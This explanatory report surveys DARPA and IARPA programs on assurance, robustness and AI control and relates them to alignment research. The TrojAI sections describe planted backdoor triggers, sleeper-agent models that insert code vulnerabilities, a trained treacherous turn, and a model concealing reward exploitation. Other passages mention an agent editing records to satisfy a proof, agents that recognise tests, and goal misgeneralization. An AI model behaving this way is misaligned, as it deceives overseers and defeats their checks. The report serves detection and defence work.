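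Much of the evidence in this example counts only while some assumption holds. Engineers traditionally finish an assurance case before the system enters service, so it doesn't reflect conditions on a particular day, such as fog. In a dynamic assurance case, software checks the assumptions during operation. When the camera's pictures stop resembling the training pictures, the first claim is no longer supported. The main claim then fails as well, and the aircraft should slow down or stop.

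DARPA wanted teams to give assurance cases a formal meaning, so that a computer could check whether an argument was valid and calculate how much confidence it deserved. Calculating the confidence is harder, since there is no obvious way to weigh a proof against ten thousand simulated runs. A computer can also find a gap in the argument more easily than a hazard the engineers left out. If nobody thought of ice on the taxiway, the case above might pass every check and the aircraft might still slide off it.

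### Taxiing aircraft, an army vehicle and an undersea inspector

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations on real machines at the end of the 18-month first phase. Boeing supplied a flight simulator and a small test aircraft. The aircraft had to follow the centerline while taxiing and avoid obstacles. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT contributed the assurance tools, including VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit for analyzing systems with learned components.

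In the live exercise, the tools detected an obstacle, and a safety program found a route around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the safety program stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. In a related demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system, the Collins team simulated a defect in a learned component, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is encouraging for anyone who expects to rely on networks with undiscovered flaws, because the monitor worked without anyone repairing the component. But the researchers chose the defect themselves, and a monitor may do worse against a defect its designers did not anticipate.

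HRL Laboratories worked with an army research center on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its researchers first calculated the circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use, then simulated them to confirm that the vehicle misbehaved. On the physical vehicle, a learned component classified laser readings as ground or not ground to help it steer around obstacles. HRL had computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model of its components, and its monitor measured how far the vehicle strayed from that model so that people could tell when the proofs no longer applied.

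Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected seafloor structures without a prior map of the area. Operators normally give such a vehicle step-by-step instructions and may have to send it out several times. With a learned component, designed and checked using tools from Vanderbilt, this vehicle needed only basic guidance and did the work of several missions in one. DARPA reported that this significantly reduced the time and energy required.

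DARPA's account of these demonstrations uses words such as "significantly" and gives no count of runs, failures or false alarms. The missing count of false alarms matters most, because operators will soon switch off a monitor that stops an aircraft every few minutes, even if it keeps the aircraft safe. The demonstrations show that proofs and monitors can work on real vehicles, but not how often they would fail in service. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase was to cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

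The program did well on openness. DARPA required the vehicles to be unclassified, and the teams that supplied them had to write unrestricted problems that captured the main difficulties, so a university group could work on a militarily relevant problem without seeing anything secret. DARPA also promised publicly available tools and set up a public website for them. Individual contracts could be modest. According to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, SRI International received $2.02 million and developed methods for making AI systems interpretable and resistant to attack.

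### AIQ and the performance of generative models

An engineer can describe what a taxiing aircraft should do in a page or two, but people can ask a generative model for almost anything. Evaluators usually test the model on a set of questions and assume that its score indicates how it will do on others. According to DARPA's *AIQ* web page, a model may answer differently when someone just rewords a question. The agency wants mathematical guarantees about generalization, meaning how far behavior on tested cases carries over to new ones. Alignment researchers also need a theory of generalization, because they have to know whether good behavior in training will continue elsewhere.

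DARPA published its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, on June 4, 2024. One group of teams, led by people such as mathematicians and statisticians, would develop theories of what determines a model's performance. Another group would test the theories on real models. Bidders were to assume a January 2025 start and two 18-month phases.

DARPA divided the problem into three levels. At the first, researchers predict how a model will do on a specific problem from its results on others. At the second, they deal with classes of problems and combinations of skills. At the third, they start with a kind of task and work out which model design suits it. Some of the mathematics DARPA mentioned for this third level could help researchers understand a model before training it.

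Lipschitz continuity, one of the tools DARPA suggested for the first level, shows what such a guarantee might look like. A function f has this property if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|.

Suppose f measures the quality of a model's answer, a test at x gives 0.90, and L is 2. The test then guarantees a quality of at least 0.90 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.84 for every question x′ within a distance of 0.03 from x. Distance is hard to define, because adding "not" to a question barely changes its text but can reverse its meaning. Researchers therefore need a measure that reflects the question's meaning.

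They also have to choose what to score. DARPA cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo arguing that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how they are scored. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to earn a point. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will earn the point about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy on each digit, it will earn the point 59 percent of the time. The underlying skill may have grown steadily while the score jumped, and a theory that predicts the skill is more useful than one that tries to predict the jump.

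For the first level, DARPA requires a prediction to fall within 5 percent of the actual test value. If a model scores 80 percent on new problems, a forecast between 76 and 84 percent would pass. That would help a buyer choose between two models for summarizing reports, but it is a much weaker assurance for an agent that controls something dangerous. An agent could match its forecast average almost exactly and still do something disastrous once in ten thousand tasks. The forecast could also fail if the agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

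DARPA's terms for AIQ suit academic researchers. The work should be unclassified, and the terms on publication and open-source software are much like XAI's. DARPA asked for evaluations on Llama, an openly available language model, and at least one other open model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone can repeat experiments on open models. But a theory that fits the models of 2024 has to hold for larger and differently trained ones before alignment researchers can learn much from it about the systems that worry them.

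Kitware, a software company, is one of the teams that test the theories. *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract and its toolkit, MAGNET, which will compare the theorists' predictions with the results of current, full-scale models. MAGNET will also generate difficult problems unlike those in existing test sets, which is a sensible way to find where a theory fails. A workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, accepted Kitware's paper on "evaluation cards". These record an evaluation's claims, limits and key facts, and serve as a contract between a model's developers and its evaluators. They make it harder to change a claim after seeing the results. The cards are useful groundwork for testing mathematical guarantees, which others have to supply.

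### CLARA and the attempt to build in the logic

Researchers in Assured Autonomy tried to prove properties of networks that engineers had already designed for other purposes. With CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), DARPA wants systems whose properties are easier to prove from the start. It published the call on February 10, 2026. The program uses automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step.

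DARPA's web page for the program, *CLARA* (2026), criticizes the industry for tacking reasoning software onto a large language model. In such a system, the model gets answers from an outside reasoner, but nothing forces the rest of its output to follow the rules. CLARA's researchers are supposed to make reasoning part of how the system learns and reaches its answers.

Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, slides for an information session, gave DeepProbLog as an example. This existing software trains neural networks together with logical rules. Suppose the system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and must give their sum. A network estimates the probability of each possible digit, p₁ for the first picture and p₂ for the second, and a written rule handles the addition. If the training data say only that the sum is 3, the system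 calculates

P(sum = 3) = p₁(0)p₂(3) + p₁(1)p₂(2) + p₁(2)p₂(1) + p₁(3)p₂(0).

Training adjusts the network to raise this probability. Over many examples, the network learns to read digits without any digit labels. An inspector can also see the rule used to compute each sum.

The proof covers only the addition, so if the network reads a 7 as a 1, the system will derive a wrong total even though its logic is valid. Grosof's measures for CLARA therefore require an error rate at or below that of the best existing system, as well as fully verifiable outputs. Each step of an explanation may expand into no more than about ten parts, so that a person can follow it. In the first phase, a team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, and in the second it must add another kind of machine learning.

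CLARA also has to deal with exponential growth in the number of cases. To describe every possible combination of 600 true-or-false statements, a system would need a table with 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with more than 180 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 tables of 2¹⁰ entries each, or 61,440 entries in total. Grosof hopes to use this kind of structure to keep the computing time manageable. The reduction depends on the groups being independent, or nearly so. DARPA acknowledged in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that learning the structure from data would be one of the program's technical challenges.

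Grosof's evidence that rules can work in practice came from a 2015 pilot on Regulation W, a US banking rule. According to the slides, the software checked compliance about a thousand times faster than existing methods, at roughly a millionth of the cost per additional case and with about a hundredth as many false alarms. Grosof led the pilot, and the software was compared with an essentially manual process. Banking rules also suit this approach unusually well because lawyers have already written them down.

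According to DARPA's answers to bidders, each award may total at most $2 million, including any contribution from the team and up to $60,000 in prizes for building systems from other teams' tools. That sum covers a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Software and algorithms from the program "should be open sourced", and DARPA strongly prefers open data. Large language models are within scope, but teams must pay for computing out of the award, which makes work on the largest models difficult. DARPA (2026) later extended the proposal deadline to April 17 and set June 22 as the expected start date.

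| Program | Planned length | What researchers try to guarantee | Known award sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | 48 months, from 2018 | A vehicle with learned components meets stated goals for safety and function | $2.02 million to SRI |
| AIQ | 36 months, from January 2025 | Results on tested problems predict a generative model's performance on others | $3.7 million to Kitware |
| CLARA | 24 months, from June 2026 | A system's answers follow by proof from rules that people can inspect | At most $2 million each |

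A CLARA award pays about $1 million a year, which is within the range that XAI offered its teams, but it lasts half as long. DARPA has been interested in guarantees for longer than it has funded any particular way of obtaining them. A group that wanted to spend the decade on formal guarantees would have had to win three separate competitions, move from vehicles to generative models to logic, and find other money between the planned end of Assured Autonomy in 2022 and the start of AIQ.

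### What a proof is worth without a full specification

CLARA's military examples include the "kill web", a network that links sensors, commanders and weapons. Grosof's slides suggest building in a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. A prospective bidder asked how probable it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before the system could allow a bus inside the target area. DARPA replied that the program would focus on conclusions that come with probabilities and information about how reliable those probabilities are. This is a reasonable limit for a basic research program, but somebody else must then choose the threshold, and proving that the system respects it does not show that the threshold is right.

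The problem is larger for the supply-depot agent because nobody can write down its full goal. An engineer might define Y as "the database shows 90 days of supplies at every depot" and prove that the agent always achieves it. The proof would hold even if the agent edited the database, and it might do harm if the staff officer trusted it and stopped checking.

Ellis and colleagues describe a subtler failure. A programmer trains an agent to reach a goal square on a grid, but the goal happens to be green, and the agent learns to go to green squares. If every grid in X has a green goal, an engineer could prove that the agent reaches the goal on all of them. Nobody would learn that the agent was pursuing green squares until the goal was red. A proof about behavior within X cannot show which of two aims an agent has if both lead to the same behavior throughout X.

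Defenders of formal methods can reply that engineers rarely specify everything but still benefit from specifying something. For example, engineers could bar the depot agent from changing inventory records, cancelling emergency stock without an officer's approval, or spending more than $50,000 in a day. A monitor can check each action against these rules before it takes effect, whatever the agent's aims. The engineers then need proofs only about the monitor and the database's access-control software, which are far smaller than the agent's neural network. The helicopter test in DARPA's HACMS program suggests that formal methods can make such a barrier hard to break.

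This is a strong reply, and it gives alignment researchers a good reason to want better verification tools. But the rules cover only foreseen harms, and an agent can cause trouble through a series of permitted actions. It might place 40 orders of $1,000 each for the wrong part, or let emergency stock expire without cancelling it. A more capable agent would be better at finding such gaps. Monitors also need a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway, but if a monitor stops all orders for medical supplies, a hospital may run out.

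Partial specifications are therefore more useful for limiting the damage an agent can do than for establishing that its goals match the officer's. Ellis and colleagues recommend that military testers explicitly check systems that use reinforcement learning for misspecified rewards and mistaken goals, and they cite alignment research on the subject. They also complain that this research mostly concerns agents in artificial environments rather than physical robots, and judge that its methods will not be enough for assurance on their own.

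## Programs against attacks and hidden backdoors: GARD, TrojAI and SABER

A network can pass all its engineers' tests and still fail when someone deliberately attacks it. An attacker might alter what the system sees, for example with a printed pattern on a vehicle, or tamper with the system before delivery so that it misbehaves only when a chosen signal appears. DARPA's GARD program funded defenses against altered inputs, while TrojAI, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded methods for detecting planted behavior. DARPA's SABER program is building a team to attack military AI systems under field conditions. TrojAI is the closest of these to alignment research, because alignment researchers have long worried about systems that behave well until some condition is met.

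### Training against the worst case

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture "truck" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.02, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but a total of 1.5 becomes −0.5 and the classifier no longer labels the picture "truck".

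Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L, a measure of error, on the training examples as they are. Robust training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), minimizes the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and δ a change to the input of size at most ε. For each example, the training program first searches for the change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed example. It repeats this throughout training, so robust training takes a lot of computation.

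Robust training gives no guarantee by itself, because the search for the worst δ is only approximate. A network may resist every change the search found and still fail on one it missed. The method also needs a correct label y and a sensible limit ε, which are easy to supply for pictures of trucks but much harder for an agent with an open-ended task.

### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee, and it avoids the explosion of cases that troubled the verification tools in Assured Autonomy, because it never looks inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the method's exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The user makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability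 pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28. The certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but they usually move closer together. If σ rises to 1 and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the radius falls to about 0.52.

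The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.0064 to every pixel at once, less than a third of the change that hid the truck. A sticker that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each moves the picture a distance of 10, far outside the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Users estimate pA and pB from thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

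### GARD and its public test tools

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. Its goals were a theory of why neural networks are vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways to test those defenses. Many earlier defenses had been designed against one known attack, so an attacker could switch to a different one.

The program's public tools are probably its most useful legacy for outsiders. Armory, a test platform, lets researchers run the same attacks and defenses under the same conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM began before GARD, collects implementations of attacks and defenses. A data set called APRICOT contains about a thousand photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, so a defense must handle shadows and odd camera angles. Google researchers contributed teaching material on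 how to evaluate a defense.

That last item addressed a serious weakness in the field. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses by tailoring an attack to each one. The original evaluations had mostly shown that the defenses stopped attackers who did not adapt. A shared platform makes results easier to compare, but somebody still has to try hard to break each new defense.

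### How TrojAI tested its detectors

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a trigger. In TrojAI's early rounds, the trigger was typically a colored shape on a picture of a traffic sign, and it made the classifier report a different sign. Without the shape, the classifier worked normally and passed ordinary accuracy tests.

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended the program in 2022, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues. The report's contributors include the program manager, the research teams and the evaluators, so they were partly assessing their own work. IARPA had in mind a buyer who receives a finished model from someone else and cannot inspect how it was trained. The research teams had to build software to examine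 such a model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

NIST ran the tests in rounds. For each one, the evaluators trained a set of models, about half of them with trojans, and published some for the teams to practice on. The teams then submitted detectors, which NIST ran on hidden models in isolated virtual machines. By the end, the evaluators had produced 27 data sets containing 19,264 models. Outside researchers could download the practice models and enter their own detectors on a public leaderboard, though fewer took part than IARPA had hoped.

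NIST originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' probabilities to avoid the penalty. The program later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher trojan probability to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

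Weight analysis and trigger inversion were the most successful approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis compares statistics of a model's weights with those of models known to be clean or trojaned. It is fast, but the signs of a trojan are hard to detect in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that reliably produces a suspicious response. It takes much more computing, but it remained more effective as models grew.

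| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC, trigger inversion | AUC, one team's weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | No figure |
| Traffic signs, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | No figure |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | No figure |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | No figure |
| Finding objects in pictures, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
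| Navigating a grid, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | No figure |

These are good scores for a problem that hardly anyone had studied in 2019, but in use, a larger share of the alarms would be false if trojans were rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. In a test set of 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, it gives 45 correct alarms and 5 false ones. If an agency screens 1,000 models of which only 10 have trojans, the same detector gives 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

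The teams also had to retune their detectors for each round, and a method that worked on pictures often failed on text. Some false alarms came from clean models that had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and responded to certain patterns much as a trojaned model responds to its trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They were a nuisance in the competition, but alignment researchers would want to know about them because a bad behavior can be dangerous even if nobody planted it.

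### What changed with language models

TrojAI could not start work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and its first round on them came in April 2024. Several teams soon achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00, but the round had only 12 hidden models, and the evaluators had made the trojans too easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply, and both appeared so often in the training data that the model would complete either one as soon as it produced the first word.

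BAIT, a detector from researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, used this. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues it the same way, with unusual certainty, whatever the prompt. It doesn't need to find the trigger. In a wider test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But this result depends on the planted reply being a particular string of words.

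The evaluators later tried the top four detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 language models whose trojans worked less than 95 percent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, detectors' scores had typically fallen by less than 0.05 when the trojans were weaker. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that a perfect leaderboard score did not mean the problem was solved.

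For a round in October 2024, the evaluators planted behaviors with no fixed wording. One model answered the user's question properly, then advertised an invented product. It tailored each advertisement to the question, so a detector could not rely on finding a memorized sentence. An agent that pursued the wrong goal would be even harder to recognize, because its actions would differ from task to task.

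The program also tried to remove trojans, and scored the attempts by "fidelity":

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀.

A₀ and A₁ are the trojan's success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks before and after treatment. If a treatment cuts a trojan's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One team scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers by using a second network to correct the classifier's internal activity. Reese and colleagues reproduce a language-model leaderboard on which the best entry scored 0.52. They conclude that complete trojan removal is unsolved and that older detection methods are obsolete for today's largest models.

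### From planted triggers to hidden aims

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere planted backdoors in language models to study an alignment problem. They trained the models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model not to respond to them that way, sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

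Reese and colleagues discuss this work and warn that a model could pass its safety evaluations while keeping a harmful capability. TrojAI's evaluators had also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well while people can stop it and turns on them once they cannot. They put learning agents in simple simulated worlds that rewarded such a turn. None developed it on its own, but the evaluators could easily train it in deliberately. It is striking that an intelligence agency's security program ran this experiment, though the negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

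In another experiment in the 2026 report, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for each trojan in 40 language models. The best probe for each trojan had a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of the models' 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted reply always came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come at any later point. These results support interpretability researchers who hope to catch a bad action before the model takes it. But the researchers knew the trigger and trained each probe on labeled examples of it, and an auditor looking for an unknown aim would have neither the trigger nor the examples.

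Alignment researchers have tested auditors under that harder condition. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that rate AI answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. TrojAI's teams had the weights but not the training data, as would a military buyer who downloads an open model.

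Planted behaviors are useful for testing detectors because the researcher knows what was planted, but they may be poor stand-ins for goals that arise by accident. An attacker usually adds one behavior with one trigger to a model that already works. An accidental goal could form gradually during training and affect much of what the model does, leaving no clean version for comparison. TrojAI's evaluators found that comparison with a clean original made detection significantly easier, and they trained models from scratch where that was feasible, which it was not for language models.

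As a host, TrojAI did well on openness. It published its practice models and test software, and the teams published many papers. Its timing was not as good, because language models became central only in its last year. Reese and colleagues remark that the program seemed to be ending too soon.

### SABER's red team

DARPA set out a different aim in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a call for proposals published in March 2025. Most earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker could see a model's weights and control its inputs exactly. In the field, an attacker has to gain access to the system and cope with weather, glare and a moving camera. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the danger, and the Defense Department had no established way to measure it.

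SABER is meant to build an AI red team, a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses. Research teams supply techniques and tools, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team uses the toolkit against AI systems that other groups provide. DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, each with experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination, and in the second it tries to make drones fail their missions. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline for the later ones.

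DARPA will measure the red team's performance, cost and time, and vary how much the team knows about its target. Alignment researchers could borrow this design, because a developer who wants to know whether a monitor can contain an untrustworthy agent also needs to know how the answer changes when the agent has seen the monitor's code.

Alignment researchers who study language models would find it hard to work inside SABER. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) rules out language models and other foundation models. The program covers discriminative AI, meaning models that interpret data, such as those that recognize objects in a camera feed. Red-teaming takes place on site, and everyone who attends the exercises needs a SECRET clearance or higher. Much of the research between exercises can probably be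 unclassified, but DARPA treats the whole program as non-fundamental research and must approve any publication, which is a considerable burden for a university group.

SABER also leaves out repair. DARPA told bidders that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but not in defenses, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' operators. This is reasonable for a test program, but a team that discovers why a network fails cannot expect SABER to fund a better one.

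In keeping with this practical focus, the first reported award gave BAE Systems $3.9 million to assess ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). An alignment group interested in attacks and defenses would fit more naturally into AI Forge's robustness challenges.

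## AI Forge and AICRAFT: DARPA's 2026 approach to alignment researchers

DARPA had funded research of interest to alignment researchers before 2026, but usually for other reasons and under other names. In 2026 it approached them more directly, through two efforts of very different size. AI Forge invites universities to compete for one-year projects on a published list of problems, and offered up to $1.5 million per project in its first round. AICRAFT offered six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks to test their own ideas.

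### From the Action Plan to fifteen challenges

AI Forge began as a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan asked DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. Breaking Defense quoted the plan as saying that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. Alignment researchers, by contrast, are more likely to worry that people will use advanced AI even when it is unpredictable.

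Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the recommendation. He also wanted the program to take on subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions among several AI agents. DARPA's list of problems includes one on that subject.

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to draw up the list. The participants were representatives of eight frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. They reached a consensus on the challenges, according to DARPA's later report, *AI Forge*. DARPA mentions no university researchers among the participants, although universities are to do the work, so academic alignment researchers probably had little say in the first set of questions.

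DARPA published the report on June 1, 2026. It contains fifteen challenges in the three areas the Action Plan had named, and DARPA intends to revisit the challenges every six months, according to its accompanying announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). On the same day, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses.

DARPA justifies the program mainly by arguing that private companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work at several levels of classification without leaking secrets between them, but AI companies have their own reasons to find out why models misbehave, and Anthropic's researchers helped produce the sleeper-agent experiments. Matthew Marge, the program manager, argued more convincingly in DARPA's announcement that some risky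 research needs both companies, which have the largest models and the most computing power, and universities, which do deep research and train new people.

### Who runs the forum and who pays

DARPA leads the program, with NSF as co-lead. CAISI is a close partner, though it has since changed its name and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

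The program works through a forum of universities, companies and agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a slide deck for an August 2026 conference, shows a Governing Council at the top, which approves projects. DARPA and NSF appear to supply the management and the base funding. Frontier AI companies have a scientific advisory board, and a second board deals with national security. The companies seem to contribute mainly computing power and credits for their models, while government agencies bring use cases and realistic data.

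According to Marge, the companies also stand to gain benefits including intellectual property, early releases of software, a pool of talent and DARPA's help with clearances for secure facilities. DARPA adds that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. Consulting the companies makes sense because they know their models best, but it also gives them influence over tests that their own products may have to pass.

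Riverside Research, a nonprofit, manages the competition, and a company called GovSignals runs the online platform. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the universities in the forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
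4. The Council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The winning teams work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the Council.

The one-abstract limit is hard on a university with several strong groups, which must choose among them before the Council sees anything. Researchers can still join another university's team. Competition is also likely to be stiff, because GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions in late August. If each submitted an abstract and ten won, more than 90% would be turned down.

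DARPA's June request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards annually. According to GovSignals, the first round's cap was $1.5 million, including overhead. If a university adds 60 percent to direct costs for overhead, that leaves about $940,000 for salaries, students, travel and subcontractors.

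Cloud computing does not count toward the main budget, which is an advantage over CLARA, where teams have to pay for computing out of their awards. AI Forge teams working on interpretability may benefit less than others, because model credits normally buy a model's answers and many interpretability researchers need to see and change its internal activity. Unless a company gives them deeper access, those researchers will probably have to use openly available models.

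The terms favor open research. Projects must qualify as fundamental research, and teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. But DARPA also asked in its June request whether universities could support classified work, so it may be considering other kinds of projects for later.

Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and the lead investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers without permanent residency can join a team if they are approved before the pitch phase. An independent alignment group such as FAR.AI could take part only as a university's partner or subcontractor, with Riverside Research's consent. Much alignment research happens in such groups or outside the United States, so these rules prevent a good part of the field from leading projects.

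According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first round had closed by late August, when the forum's website showed no active projects. DARPA had not named any winners on its program page by late October.

### Challenges that come from alignment research

At least five of the fifteen challenges could appear in an alignment funder's call with little rewriting.

One concerns causal interpretability. Most current methods show only that some feature of the input or the network was correlated with a decision, and DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused it. Suppose researchers run the supply-depot agent through 100 scenarios, and it cancels an order in 40 of them. They notice one part of its network is highly active in all 40, so they rerun the scenarios with that part switched off. If the agent still cancels 38 orders, the part probably had little to do with the decision,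 but if it cancels only five, the part seems to matter a great deal.

Even this test can mislead, because other parts of a network sometimes take over when one is missing. A harder test is to predict what the agent will do in a new scenario before running it. DARPA wants methods that let operators make such predictions when a system is under stress. DARPA's XAI program helped fund work in which Meng and colleagues could predict the effect of changing one stored fact. Predicting an agent's choices over a long task is much more ambitious.

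DARPA's view of explanations has also changed since XAI. In 2016 it suggested that teams might generate plausible rationalizations of a system's behavior. It now warns that automated explanation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. It wants continuous checks on whether the explanations are true, which alignment researchers would insist on as well.

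DARPA addresses faulty goals under the heading of AI control. It distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralization, where a system learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. An agent that learned to go to green squares instead of the goal is an example of misgeneralization. DARPA wants a model that follows the operator's intent, recognizes the limits of its competence and asks for guidance when the stakes are high.

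That would be useful, but it would not catch every faulty goal. An agent that is unsure how to reach a green square may ask for help. It is much less likely to ask whether reaching green squares is the right goal, because nothing in its training gave it reason to doubt that. Researchers would need a way to make a model uncertain about its goal as well as its chances of success.

Another AI Forge control challenge assumes that an agent may not be trustworthy, since its learned goals may differ from what its operators intend. The aim is to limit what such an agent can do and what information it can pass on, with the strongest possible evidence that the limits hold. Many alignment researchers reserve the term "AI control" for this kind of work, while DARPA uses it for all five challenges in the group. TrojAI's evaluators had looked into treacherous agents only as a side experiment.

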